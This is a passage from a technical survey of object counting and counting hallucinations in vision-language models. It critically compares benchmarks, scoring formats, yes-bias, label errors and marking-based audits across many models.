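Zhang and colleagues call an average error of around 2 disastrous and compare it with 3.56 for random guessing. But guessing evenly between one and ten is an easy baseline to beat, because it gives "nine" as often as "two", although two is a far more common answer. A fairer baseline would always give the same sensible number.

The study has no such baseline, but we can estimate one. Suppose 20% of the answers are one, 18% two, 15% three, 12% four, 9% five, 7% six, 5% seven, 4% eight and 3% nine, and the last 7% average twelve. Random guessing on this mix has a mean absolute error of 3.6, which fits the published figure. Always answering "three" has an error of about 2.3, and other mixes that fit equally well put this error between about 2.0 and 2.4. On this measure, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2 may be no better than a program that doesn't use the picture, and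 LLaVA-1.5 is only slightly better.

The models look better on macro-F1. Always answering with the same number gives 100% recall and at most about 20% precision for that number, and an F1 of zero for the nine others, so the macro-F1 can't be much above 3. All four models score around 19 or 20. They clearly get information about number from the image, but occasional large mistakes erase most of their advantage in mean absolute error. As the researchers argue, the two scores together are more informative than either alone.

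The labels are another weak point. A presence label is correct as long as the workers found one object of the class, but a count is correct only if they found all of them. If workers overlook 3% of objects, a picture with one labelled object is rarely affected, while 24% of the pictures with nine objects get a wrong count:

$$1 - 0.97^9 \approx 0.24$$

The 3% is only an illustration, but the re-examination of POPE's images found objects that COCO's workers had missed, such as people behind glass. Zhang and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand but don't report an error rate. Missing labels make a correct count look like an overcount, so overcounts can overstate how many objects a model invents. But missing labels are unlikely to explain an average error of two, because most labelling mistakes would change the count by only about one.

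The study also leaves out questions about absent objects, because there would have been far too many and because LLaVA correctly answered zero for 95% of a random selection. The second reason is weak, since random absent objects are the easiest kind, as the POPE results showed. A later section discusses *HoloCount*, a July 2026 benchmark with a category for these null-target questions.

Finally, the scores come from 2023 models, so they should not be used to judge how well current models count. The argument about what a yes can't reveal doesn't depend on those models.

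### Asking a model to check a number

A yes/no question can also name a number, as in "There are 3 dogs in this picture, is that correct?" Zhang and colleagues tested such questions in three ways. In the first, the stated number was always the true one. In the second, it was the number the model had given when asked to count. In the third, it was the true number about half of the time and otherwise a number close to it.

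| Model | Yes to the true number | Yes to its own count | Accuracy, half true and half false | Yes to a false nearby number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.9% | 84.3% | 64.9% | 46% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.5% | 92.0% | 60.4% | 55% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.2% | 94.8% | 51.3% | 97% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 75.1% | 74.2% | 61.8% | 52% |

The last column is calculated from the accuracy and yes-rate in the third set-up, using the same formula as for a balanced set of presence questions. The paper doesn't report it.

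This format can make a model look much better at counting than it is. InstructBLIP was right 99% of the time when every statement was true, but only 51% of the time when about half were false, because it answered yes to almost everything. The other three models distinguished true numbers from false ones, but weakly. LLaVA-1.5-7B accepted three-quarters of the true numbers and nearly half of the false ones.

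A model that answers yes to most numbers will also answer yes to contradictory ones. Given a picture of one motorcycle, LLaVA answered yes when asked whether there were two, and also when asked whether there was one. Zhang and colleagues compared replies about the true number with replies about the model's own count, and report that this happened in 41% of cases, against 25% for a model that answers at random. That baseline assumes yes and no are equally likely. A model that answered yes at random to three-quarters of all questions would say yes to both in 56% of pairs, so much of the contradiction could come from the familiar bias towards yes.

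### Do models stand by their own counts?

Excluding InstructBLIP, the models gave a number and then denied it for an average of 16.5% of counts. Zhang and colleagues treat these denials as inconsistency and suggest that the underlying uncertainty contributes to wrong counts. But a model is right to deny a wrong count, and by that standard the models denied too few of their counts.

The published figures set a limit on how many of its wrong counts LLaVA-1.5-7B could have caught. It said no to 15.7% of its own counts, and 43.7% of its replies in this set-up were correct. If every no fell on a wrong count, the remaining 28% of correct replies were yeses to right counts, and the other 72% of its counts were wrong. It then rejected

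$$\frac{15.7}{72} \approx 22\%$$

of its wrong counts. If some of the noes fell on right counts, the share is lower. The same calculation gives at most 11% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, 7% for InstructBLIP and 35% for MiniGPT-v2.

By contrast, LLaVA-1.5 would deny nearly four-fifths of the objects it had invented in its descriptions, according to the estimate in the previous section. Asking a model to check itself works much better for an invented dining table than for a nonexistent fifth chair. This may be because the model added the table based on the text it had already written, so checking the picture corrects the error, whereas looking at the chairs again gives the same wrong impression.

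### A whole range of numbers

Asking many number-checking questions about the same image reveals more than asking one. Che and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B an image and asked whether it contained 0 objects of some kind, then 1, and so on up to 100. The model typically said yes to a band of neighbouring numbers. The band was narrow and stable for a few umbrellas in plain view, but wide for crowded or partly hidden objects, where the answers inside it switched between yes and no. For a flock of pigeons, the model could still tell "tens of" from "millions".

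These bands suggest a more charitable reading of the contradictions that Zhang and colleagues found. A person who glances at a shelf and estimates about fifteen books might agree to both fourteen and sixteen. A model with only an approximate count may likewise answer yes to both, although the wording of the questions invites an exact answer. A general bias towards yes would also widen the band, and the test cannot distinguish the two explanations.

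A single counting question can't show the width of the band, since the answer "15" looks equally confident whether the model is sure or guessing. Measuring the width takes about a hundred questions for each kind of object in each image. A benchmark that asks only one or two of them reveals little about the band, and its result depends on where the stated number falls. A model that accepts any number within two of the truth will seem to count perfectly if the false statements are off by five, and not to count at all if they are off by one.

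### Comparing two kinds of object

Zhang and colleagues also asked which of two kinds of object there were more of, such as backpacks or dogs. This could be easier than counting because it doesn't require exact numbers. The models answered 38% to 48% of the questions correctly, while choosing randomly between "first", "second" and "same" would give about 33%. When the questions were multiple-choice with lettered options, accuracy was 37% to 44%, and a model that always picked the same letter could have scored above 40%. InstructBLIP gave no usable answers to that version.

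Swapping the order of the two objects changed the verdict in about 25% of cases with the plain question and about 80% with the lettered one. In the lettered version, the swap also moves the correct option from A to B, so a model that always answers B reverses its verdict. The 80% is therefore better evidence of a preference for certain letters than of confusion about the objects.

The models' comparisons also agreed with their own counts only 32% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. This failure seems real, because even a model that counts badly could subtract its own two numbers, but these models evidently don't make comparisons that way. Benchmarks still mix these formats. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, for example, groups exact counts, comparisons and stated quantities under counting.

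### Training on several forms of the question

If inconsistency contributes to wrong counts, training a model to be consistent should improve its counting. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 233,000 questions from COCO's training images. The direct method trained a model on plain counting questions. The consistency method asked it to check a stated number and then count, or to compare two kinds of object and then count both. The researchers adjusted only the mapping between the vision encoder and the language model.

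| Model | Training | Macro-F1 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 18.6 | 1.84 |
| | Direct | 19.0 | 1.68 |
| | Consistency, both forms | 21.2 | 1.65 |
| InstructBLIP | None | 20.1 | 2.35 |
| | Direct | 23.5 | 1.63 |
| | Consistency, both forms | 25.5 | 1.50 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | None | 19.5 | 2.05 |
| | Direct | 21.9 | 1.61 |
| | Consistency, both forms | 22.8 | 1.61 |

The paper's headline result is an 8% relative improvement in macro-F1 over direct training, averaged over the three models. The absolute gains are 0.9 to 2.2 points, and MiniGPT-v2's mean absolute error didn't improve.

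It is also unclear whether consistency caused the improvement. The combined method used 333,000 training items, 100,000 more than the direct one, and each comparison item asked for two counts instead of one. Training on comparisons alone, with 100,000 items, gave a lower macro-F1 than direct training for InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2. Training on number-checking alone is the fairest test because it used as many items as the direct method. Compared with direct training, it raised macro-F1 for LLaVA (19.8 against 19.0) and MiniGPT-v2 (22.5 against 21.9), left it unchanged for InstructBLIP, and increased the mean absolute error for all three. The researchers suspect that the training data, which they had not rebalanced, biased the models towards small numbers.

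Ordinary training on counting, which required no new method, had the larger effect in the table. It cut InstructBLIP's mean absolute error from 2.35 to 1.63 without changing the vision encoder, so at least part of the original error must have come from how the model used the encoder's output. After training, all three models were still off by at least 1.5 objects on average.

### "Counting" scores that come from yes/no questions

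Many papers report a counting score without asking a model to count. The score most often comes from *MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark with 14 kinds of task. Its "count" part has 30 COCO images, each with two yes/no questions that check a number, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. Fu, Chen and colleagues had also tried multiple-choice questions but found them too complicated for the models of the time.

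A model's MME score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly plus the percentage of images for which it answers both questions correctly, for a maximum of 200. On the count questions, mPLUG-Owl, VisualGLM-6B and PandaGPT answered 50% of the questions correctly but did not get both right for any image, the same result as a model that always says yes. Muffin, the best of the 30 models, answered 86.7% of the questions correctly and got both right for 76.7% of the images.

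The LLaVA entry, which its total score suggests is LLaVA-1.5-13B, got 85% of the questions and 70% of the pairs right. The same model gave the exact number for only about 30% of the questions from Zhang and colleagues, if its replies about its own counts are a guide. A model that counted first and then compared its count with the stated number would get both questions of a pair right only when its count was exact, so the gap between 70% and 30% needs explaining. MME's pictures are probably much easier, and the model probably also accepts the right number when given it, even when it can't produce that number itself. The 70% is also uncertain, because with 30 images its 95% margin of error is about 16 points either way.

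*PhD* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) built a larger set. It took counting questions with known answers from an older dataset and turned each into two yes/no questions, one with the right number and one with a wrong number. This gave 5,688 questions about ordinary photographs. Its score, the PhD Index, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes and accuracy on those whose correct answer is no. A model that always says yes scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5.

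On this scale, Qwen-VL scored 0.61 for counting and LLaVA-1.6-13B scored 0.59, only slightly better than chance, while both scored almost 0.79 for the presence of objects. When Liu and colleagues put a passage that contradicted the picture before the question, the counting scores fell to 0.17 and 0.06, even though the prompt included an instruction to trust the image. Models can evidently follow a number in the text over what the image shows. This could affect every number-checking question, because the question itself contains a number.

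The results also still show a lean towards yes. The ten open models said yes to between 51% and 81% of all the benchmark's questions, and their ranking by PhD Index was almost exactly the reverse of their ranking by yes-rate (correlation −0.99). GPT-4o, tested on a sample of 2,000, said yes to 46%.

Reports of such scores often don't make the format clear. *RelCheck* (September 2026) still uses MME's count questions as one of four hallucination tests. It correctly describes them as pairs of yes/no questions, but a reader who sees only a column labelled "Count" could easily mistake the score for the share of correct counts.

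### The same items in both forms

MME and the study by Zhang and colleagues use different pictures, which could explain why their results differ. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, avoid this problem with VHTest, a benchmark that uses the same pictures for both kinds of question. It has 1,200 items on eight subjects, including 150 on counting, and each item has an open version and a yes/no version.

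They made the images deliberately hard. They first looked for pairs of COCO images that CLIP, the encoder inside many of these models, represents as nearly identical although another encoder tells them apart. People wrote questions about these images, and GPT-4V's mistakes on them served as raw material for a description of what makes counting difficult, such as objects that are tightly packed, overlap or differ in size. An image generator then produced new pictures from that description. A person wrote a question for each picture and discarded the picture if no question had a clear answer. For the second version, they turned each question into a yes/no question, with yes correct for half of the benchmark. The counting scores were:

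| Model | "How many?" | Yes/no version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 21.3% | 51.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 19.3% | 52.0% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 2.7% | 52.7% |

On the open question, GPT-4V and LLaVA did far better than MiniGPT-v2, which got only four of the 150 right. On the yes/no version, all three scored at chance and their order was reversed, though only two questions separated first from last. The researchers tested four more models, including Gemini and Qwen-VL, on the yes/no version only, and these scored between 48.0% and 50.7%. A developer with only the yes/no scores could not tell the seven models apart.

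It would be wrong to conclude that the yes/no version is easier because 51% is more than 21%. Guessing earns almost nothing when the answer can be any number, and it earns 50% when the answer is yes or no. If GPT-4V had used its count on the 21.3% of items it could count and guessed on the others, it would have scored about 61% on the yes/no version. It scored about ten points less. With 150 items this could be partly bad luck, but LLaVA also fell short of its expected score, by about eight points. **For these two models, the yes/no format didn't inflate a weak ability to count so much as hide it.**

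Over all eight subjects, the three models rank in the same order on the yes/no questions as on the open questions, but the differences between them are smaller. GPT-4V averaged 38.3% on the open questions and MiniGPT-v2 averaged 7.5%, a gap of 31 points. On the yes/no questions, the gap was ten points.

VHTest is a poor guide to how often models miscount ordinary pictures. GPT-4V answered 60% of the counting questions about the original COCO images correctly, nearly three times its score on the generated ones. The comparison between question formats is still sound because both use the same difficult pictures.

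The open version took more work because the researchers read and judged every reply by hand. Counting alone rarely requires this, but extracting the number automatically can go wrong. For example, the reply "I see 2 rows of 4 chairs, so 8" contains three numbers. *UNICBench* (2026) tells models to respond with only a number and, if one doesn't comply, looks for a marked or final number before taking the first one. *CounterCount* (2026) asks the model itself which number is its answer.

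Counting questions can also miss hallucinations, because errors within a count can cancel out. Suppose a room has six chairs. A model that overlooks two of them and mistakes two stools for chairs will answer "six". Exact accuracy and mean absolute error will both score this answer as perfect, even though the model counted two chairs that don't exist. To catch this, a tester has to ask where each chair is.

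## How well do current models count, and what are their errors made of?

*Give the Model a Finger*, a study from October 2026, checked which objects a model counts by having it mark each one. It also measured how far nine models could count without marks. The 682 test images were 302 pictures of dots, 180 photographs with 2 to 10 objects, and 200 crowded photographs with 8 to 80.

### How far models can count

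All nine models counted up to four dots almost perfectly. To compare them beyond that, the researchers calculated each model's counting range, the largest number of dots up to which its exact accuracy stays at 80% or more. The last three columns of the table give the percentage of exact counts on 240 images given to every model.

| Model | Counting range | Dots | 2–10 objects | 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
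| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 100 | 89 | 52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 96 | 92 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 72 | 74 | 24 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7 | 48 | 66 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 7 | 36 | 71 | 23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 48 | 67 | 12 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 52 | 62 | 11 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 54 | 59 | 14 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 66 | 74 | 22 |

Some of the ranges are very uncertain. Grok 4.20 has the shortest range but counted more dot pictures correctly than five of the other models. The researchers tested it on only about four pictures per number, and the 95% confidence interval for its range runs from 3 to 20. The gap between the two strongest Gemini models and the rest is much too large to be due to this kind of sampling error.

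Gemini 3.7 Flash counted the dots correctly in every dot picture in the shared subset, including some with dozens of dots, but counted the objects correctly in only about half of the crowded photographs, so the number of objects alone doesn't explain the failures. Its accuracy fell from 70% on photographs with 8 to 15 objects to 23% on those with 61 to 80. Real objects overlap, vary in size and blend into the background, and people may also have miscounted some of them when labeling the photographs. Gemini 3.7 Flash's wrong answers on crowded photographs were off by six or seven objects on average.

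For these counts, the researchers asked for only a number, but some models generated hidden reasoning before answering. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically used 480 hidden tokens per answer, and over 3,000 for pictures of 150 dots. The Qwen models used none. When the researchers turned off GPT-5 mini's hidden reasoning, its counting range fell from 7 to 2.

### Why benchmark scores differ so much

*Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the simplest pictures of any of these tests. A program drew triangles, squares and circles of equal size on a white background, without overlaps. The researchers tested eight models on pictures with one, two or three types of shape and 1 to 20 of each type.

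To make *CountQA* realistic, Tamarapalli, Grover and colleagues (2025) photographed 1,001 everyday scenes, such as fruit in a bowl or cars in a car park. They counted the objects on the spot, where they could look from several angles, and then checked that the objects were countable in the photograph. Half of the 1,528 questions have an answer of nine or less, and the highest answer is 400.

*UNICBench* (2026) is the most extreme benchmark, with an average of 356 people in each of its crowd pictures. Its 5,300 images come largely from existing datasets of crowds, wildlife, aerial views and everyday objects.

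| Test | Models tested | Best model | Exact counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, one type of shape | 8 | Qwen2.5 72B | 60% |
| Guo and colleagues, three types | 8 | Qwen2.5 72B | 45% |
| Tamarapalli and colleagues | 15 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% |
| *UNICBench* | 21 | InternVL3.5-241B | 21.9% |

On pictures with only one type of shape, the best score Guo and colleagues report is 60%, which contradicts their conclusion that models count reliably in this case. The errors were small, though. Qwen2.5 72B's average error on these pictures was 4% of the true number, and since 40% of its answers were wrong, its wrong answers were off by about 10% on average. The score drops to 45% with three types of shape, but those pictures also have about three times as many shapes, so the models may have confused the types or struggled with the crowding.

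On the photographs by Tamarapalli and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact number for 60% of questions with answers from one to five, 39% of those with answers from 11 to 20, and 14% of those with answers above 50. It was within 10% of the true number for 58% of all questions. Three LLaVA models gave the exact number for only 8% to 11% of questions.

On *UNICBench*, only three of the 21 models were right more than half the time, even when an answer within 20% of the truth counted as correct. The best, InternVL3.5-241B, reached 57%. Its counts were off by an average of 1.9 on images with up to ten objects, 10 on those with 11 to 100, and 356 on those with more than 100.

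The error of 1.9 is surprisingly high for so few objects. GPT-5 mini had a similar error of 2.1 on these easy images, but an error of only 0.5 on the photographs of 2 to 10 objects in *Give the Model a Finger*. It was allowed slightly more reasoning in the second test, but most of the difference probably comes from the images. A model's score on one counting benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its score on another, even when the numbers of objects are similar.

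### The newest models

Most of these models are now several generations old. The *Object Counting Benchmark* from Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision tools, has results from November 2026. Its questions are practical, such as how many capsules remain in a blister pack or how many workers are standing on a grid of steel bars. At low reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Neon answered 92.3% correctly, Gemini 4 Carbon 90.1% and GPT-6.2 Sol 88.3%. Roboflow's *Vision Evals* puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 86.5% and Gemini 4 Argon at 86.0%. With high effort, Claude Fable 5.2 rose to 92.8%. GPT-6 Astra scored 80.2% at low effort and 81.1% at high effort, according to Roboflow's *Claude Opus 4.6 vs GPT-6 Astra*.

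These scores differ by multiples of about 1.35 points, which suggests the test has only 74 images. A score of 92% would then have a margin of error of about six points either way, so the ranking of the top models is unreliable. The scores also depend on how replies are parsed. For the headline scores, a language model judges whether each reply gives the right number. If only replies containing exactly one number can count as correct, Claude Fable 5.2's low-effort score appears to fall from 86.5% to 59.5%.

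Models did worse on *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, October 2026), a harder test built from 546 photographs with mirrors or glass, in which one object can appear several times. One photograph shows five cats, but two of them are the same cat seen directly and in a mirror, so there are only four. The researchers asked 40 models how many objects were visible and how many were really there, along with related questions such as how many cats were visible only as reflections.

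Some questions ask for a count of everything visible, reflections included, which requires no reasoning about mirrors. The correct answer to these questions averages about 11. Gemini 3.7 Flash was off by 2.7 on average and GPT-6 Astra by 3.0, while five people who answered the same questions were off by 0.04. Wrong labels can't explain a gap this large, because the people's answers would have differed from them too. A stricter measure is how often every question about a given kind of object in a picture is answered correctly, with seven questions per case on average. Gemini 3.7 Flash did this in 13.4% of cases, compared with 96% for people. No other model reached 8%.

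### Presence scores beside counting scores

None of these counting studies ran POPE, so the comparison below combines results from different papers. The first presence score comes from Xie and colleagues' questions about every COCO class, converted to a balanced test with randomly chosen absent objects. The other two are the POPE scores listed in *DEEPO*.

| Model | F1 on presence questions | Exact counts |
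|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | about 95 | 62% with 2–10 objects, 11% with 8–80 |
| GPT-4o | 86.9 | 16.6% on UNICBench |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.3 | 16.6% on UNICBench |

The two columns can't be compared directly, because guessing scores far higher on yes/no questions than on counts. Still, Qwen3-VL-8B miscounts a handful of objects more than a third of the time, which a developer who saw only the first column might not expect. GPT-4o is more than five points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on POPE but level with it on exact counts. Three models are too few to tell whether the two abilities are generally correlated.

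### How the audit works

The marking test in *Give the Model a Finger* borrows from the way children learn to count by touching each object while saying a number. It has four steps:

1. The model receives a picture and a request to count, for example, the apples. It replies with a list of coordinates, one point per apple.
2. A program draws a numbered mark at each point. The program can't recognise objects, so a misplaced mark stays where the model put it.
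3. The model sees the marked picture, along with a prompt to check for apples with no mark or more than one. It can add marks or start over, with up to six rounds in total, and then gives its answer.
4. A second program compares the marks with the apple centres that people recorded. It pairs each mark with at most one apple, keeping the total distance as small as possible, and rejects pairs that are too far apart. The limit is usually half the typical distance between neighbouring apples.

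A mark matched to an apple is on target. An unmatched mark is a duplicate if it lies close to an apple that already has a mark, and a phantom if no apple is nearby. An unmatched apple is an omission.

Every object is either marked or omitted, and every mark is on target, a duplicate or a phantom. It follows that

$$\text{marks} - \text{objects} = \text{duplicates} + \text{phantoms} - \text{omissions}$$

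In the paper's main example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is given a photograph of 25 apples. It places 24 marks, all on apples, misses one apple and answers 24. The equation gives 24 − 25 = 0 + 0 − 1. The answer is wrong, but the model didn't count anything that wasn't there.

The opposite happened with a photograph of 46 logs. Gemini 3.1 Pro first answered 32 without marking the logs. It then placed 46 marks and answered 46, which is correct, but the marks covered only 44 logs. One log was marked twice and one mark was on no log, so the two extra marks offset the two missed logs.

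### Mostly missed objects, with a caveat about phantoms

The table gives four models' results per 100 real objects, with dots and crowded photographs combined. The last column is the difference between the number of marks and the number of objects.

| Model | On target | Omitted | Duplicates | Phantoms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.5 | 14.5 | 1.3 | 12.6 | −0.6 |
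| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72.4 | 27.6 | 3.9 | 21.2 | −2.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | 52.6 | 47.4 | 10.2 | 100.4 | +63.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20.6 | 79.4 | 2.2 | 31.9 | −45.3 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash places almost exactly the right number of marks overall, even though it leaves about one object in seven unmarked. GPT-5 mini marks only a fifth of the objects correctly. Grok 4.5 places as many marks where there is no object as there are objects in the picture.

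The phantom column overstates the rate of hallucinated objects because it includes misplaced marks for real ones. If a model marks a real apple slightly too far to the left, the mark counts as a phantom and the apple as an omission. This can also happen with a long object if the model marks one end and the human label is in the middle. When the researchers raised the distance limit by 50%, Gemini 3.7 Flash's phantoms fell from 12.6 to 7.3 and Grok 4.5's from 100.4 to 57.1. Some of those marks were then counted as duplicates and others as on target.

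GPT-5 mini's audit results may reflect imprecise marking more than a failure to see objects. Even its on-target marks were typically off-centre by 4% of the image's shorter side, about 25 times as far as Gemini 3.7 Flash's. When it counted without marking, it got 48% of the dot pictures right, which it could not have done if it had overlooked four-fifths of the dots.

The audit is more informative about models that can point accurately, and in crowded photographs their most common error is omission. For every 100 objects in these photographs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 38.1 omissions, 24.8 phantoms and 4.4 duplicates. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 28.7 omissions and only 1.8 duplicates. Misplaced marks add equally to omissions and phantoms, so the excess of omissions means that these models skip objects more often than they add them. Children who lose their place while counting a large group also skip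 objects more often than they count them twice.

### Is this how models normally count?

Across nine models and three sets of images, marking clearly improved accuracy in two of 27 comparisons and clearly reduced it in four. The largest gain was 14 points, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on dots, and the largest loss was 30 points, for GPT-5 mini on dots. No model clearly gained or lost on crowded photographs. These results don't consistently fit either the idea that marking simply makes a model's usual method visible, which should leave answers largely unchanged, or the idea that the usual method is a rough estimate, which careful marking should improve.

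Individual answers also changed. On crowded photographs, the number of marks matched the model's earlier unmarked answer in only 10% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, so models probably don't first estimate a number and then draw that many marks.

A further experiment supports this for the models that point well. After a model placed its marks, the researchers secretly removed one that was on target. Gemini 3.7 Flash replaced the missing mark in 84% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 57%. Their final answers matched the number of visible marks in 84% and 87% of cases, respectively. The researchers conclude that for such models the marks are the computation. That fairly describes what happens during marking, but the experiment doesn't show that the models count the same way when someone just asks "How many apples are there?"

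Other results in the study suggest that models don't rely only on their marks to get the number. When a model's answer differed from its number of marks, the answer was closer to the true count 83% of the time. In another version of the test, where models could place only one mark per round, Gemini 3.7 Flash stopped early and left 68% of the dots unmarked, yet it still answered correctly for 85% of the pictures.

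The audit is therefore direct evidence only about marked counts. Unmarked counts show the same overall tendency, since models in this study mostly undercounted beyond their counting range, and *UNICBench* found that the typical error was often an undercount. But a count that is too low can still include extra objects, and the total doesn't show how many.

Other ways of organising the count have had mixed results too. Reasoning step by step in words raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on crowded photographs from 23% to 41%, the largest gain from any method on those photographs. But it shortened Gemini 3.7 Flash's counting range from 150 dots to 80. In six of its 30 written answers for pictures with 80 or more dots, Gemini 3.7 Flash counted row by row, and all six were exact. In the other 24, it divided the picture into regions and added up an estimate for each, which gave the exact number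 eight times.

Dividing up the picture can reduce accuracy in other ways. When the researchers cut crowded photographs into four overlapping parts and had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite count each one, accuracy fell to 3%, partly because the model counted objects on the borders twice. Guo and colleagues report lower accuracy for seven of the eight models they told to count the left half of a picture and then the right.

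### Favourite numbers

Some wrong counts may not come from missed or invented objects. *CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,600 short videos of identical cubes or balls, 100 for each of 26 totals between 5 and 50. None of the 16 models tested gave the exact number for more than 27.6% of the videos. Each model gave certain numbers far too often. Its accuracy was high when the true number was one of these, and much lower for the numbers next to it.

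Accuracy peaked at particular numbers rather than falling steadily as the number rose, as it would if larger numbers were simply harder. This suggests that the models were often choosing a familiar answer of roughly the right size. In GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the effect showed up only as small irregularities. Video also adds a difficulty that photographs don't have, because objects can move out of view, and at least one does in 83% of the clips.

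Most benchmarks have too few questions for each number to detect this habit. Chapus and colleagues examined nine earlier video benchmarks and found that the three most common answers made up between 45% and 93% of the answers in each. A model that favoured those answers would do well. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's unmarked counts of still images also look more like estimates than careful counts. *Give the Model a Finger* reports that when pictures were flipped left to right, the model gave the same number only 36% of the time, although its accuracy barely changed. If a model answers "20" for 19 objects because 20 is its usual answer for a medium-sized group, it may not have invented any particular object.

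## Do models give a number for things that are not in the image?

"Is there a dog in the image?" leaves open whether there is one. "How many dogs are there?" suggests that there is at least one, because people seldom ask for a number unless they expect it to be above zero. Zero is a valid answer, but to give it a model has to reject what the question suggests. Other open questions, such as "What colour is the dog?", assume even more, because any colour the model names is wrong if the image has no dog.

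A null-target question asks for a count of something absent, so any answer above zero is both a wrong count and an object hallucination. There are no real objects to miss, so missed objects can't offset invented ones, and the mean absolute error is the average number of invented objects per question. When a model wrongly answers yes to a presence question, the answer doesn't show whether it would have counted one object or seven.

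### Questions whose answer is "none"

Older question sets hardly tested this. In *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2023) found that only 0.4% of the questions in existing datasets had an answer such as "none", "nobody", "nowhere" or "zero". They used ChatGPT to help write 29,500 more. ChatGPT first listed objects that an image's caption didn't mention, some closely related to the scene and others not. The researchers put these objects into question templates, which ChatGPT then reworded. Human judges found about 92% of a sample valid, compared with only about half when ChatGPT wrote the questions in a single step.

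Of the ten models tested, a small model called GIT did best on the negative questions, answering 9.5% correctly. On questions with ordinary answers, the models scored between 14% and 41%.

The scoring exaggerated the failure. An answer had to match the reference exactly, so "nothing" was marked wrong where the reference was "none". When Lovenia and colleagues accepted any of eight negative words, GIT's score rose to 17.9% and InstructBLIP's rose from 8.0% to 17.7%. They acknowledge that, even then, a model asked "Where is the spoon in the picture?" got no credit for answering "There is no spoon in the picture".

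GIT also answered 34.9% of the negative questions from older datasets correctly, compared with 4.0% of the new ones. Lovenia and colleagues attribute this gap to the more varied wording of the new questions. But GIT had been trained on visual question answering, and it may have learned when the older datasets expect "none" or "0".

Lovenia and colleagues found that most of the models with such training hallucinated less when the question began with "How many" or "Who" than when it asked about a colour, an object or a location. They suggest this is because the answers to counting questions in the training data fall in a narrow range, mostly numbers up to five. Another likely reason is that a model can reject the assumption that the object is present and still give a number, by answering "zero". Among open questions, then, "how many?" is a fairly mild test of whether a model will go along with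 a false assumption. These models also did worse when the absent object was closely related to the scene, as they do on POPE.

*FIHA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from *Measuring the Measurers*, automates the whole process. It extracts objects, attributes and relations from an image or its caption and uses them to fill in question templates, including "how many" questions. To make a negative question, it replaces something present with something absent, so the expected answer becomes "none", "nobody" or "nowhere".

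FIHA also counts an answer as wrong if the model got an earlier question it depends on wrong. For example, a question about a bicycle's colour depends on whether there is a bicycle, so a model that misjudges the bicycle's presence gets no credit for its colour. This rule lowered accuracy by 2.7% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and by 29.6% for mPLUG-Owl. Weaker models evidently gave many correct answers about the properties of objects whose presence they had misjudged. A null-target question, by contrast, is a dependent question asked when its condition is false.

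The FIHA results can't show how often models gave a number for something absent. FIHA reports no separate score for negative open questions, and its score for all open questions measures only how similar an answer's text is to the reference. On COCO images, MiniGPT-4 scored 21.6 on this measure and LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 20.9, although their accuracies on the yes/no questions were 23.5% and 78.9%. Since the measure barely separates these two models, it is of little use for distinguishing an answer of "none" from "two".

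### HoloCount's three traps

Deng, Qiao and Wan (2026), in *HoloCount*, give null-target questions a score of their own. Their benchmark, from July, has 2,480 questions in 20 subsets. Six subsets cover plain counting and counting by colour, material, size, action or some other attribute. Seven add a step of reasoning, such as counting within a marked region or working out how many more apples than oranges there are. The last seven make counting harder. Four of these use crowded, aerial, tiny or partly hidden objects, and the other three invite a wrong number:

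- The 250 null-target questions ask about something absent, which may suit the scene or have nothing to do with it.
- The 163 prior-conflict questions are about familiar things with the wrong number of parts, such as a lobster with one claw or a cat with three legs. Google's image generator produced the pictures, and people kept only those in which the number was clear.
- The 200 visual-distractor questions are about objects with lookalikes in the same picture. For example, a model has to count the real apples and leave out the plastic ones.

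All models were told to reply with only a single integer. A program extracted the number, and only an exact match counted as correct.

Deng and colleagues tested 30 models. They say plain counting scores were often above 85%, but only seven of the 19 open models reached that level, and scores ranged from 61.0% to 92.9%. Scores were considerably lower on questions that required extra reasoning. InternVL3.5-38B answered 79.7% of the plain questions correctly but only 35.0% of those about the difference between two counts. On synthetic pictures crowded with symbols, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49%, while most open models scored below 10%.

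The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the three traps for ten of the models.

| Model | Absent objects | Wrong number of parts | Lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 98.0 | 42.3 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2 | 35.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.4 | 37.4 | 64.0 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 96.0 | 27.0 | 61.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.6 | 48.5 | 78.5 |
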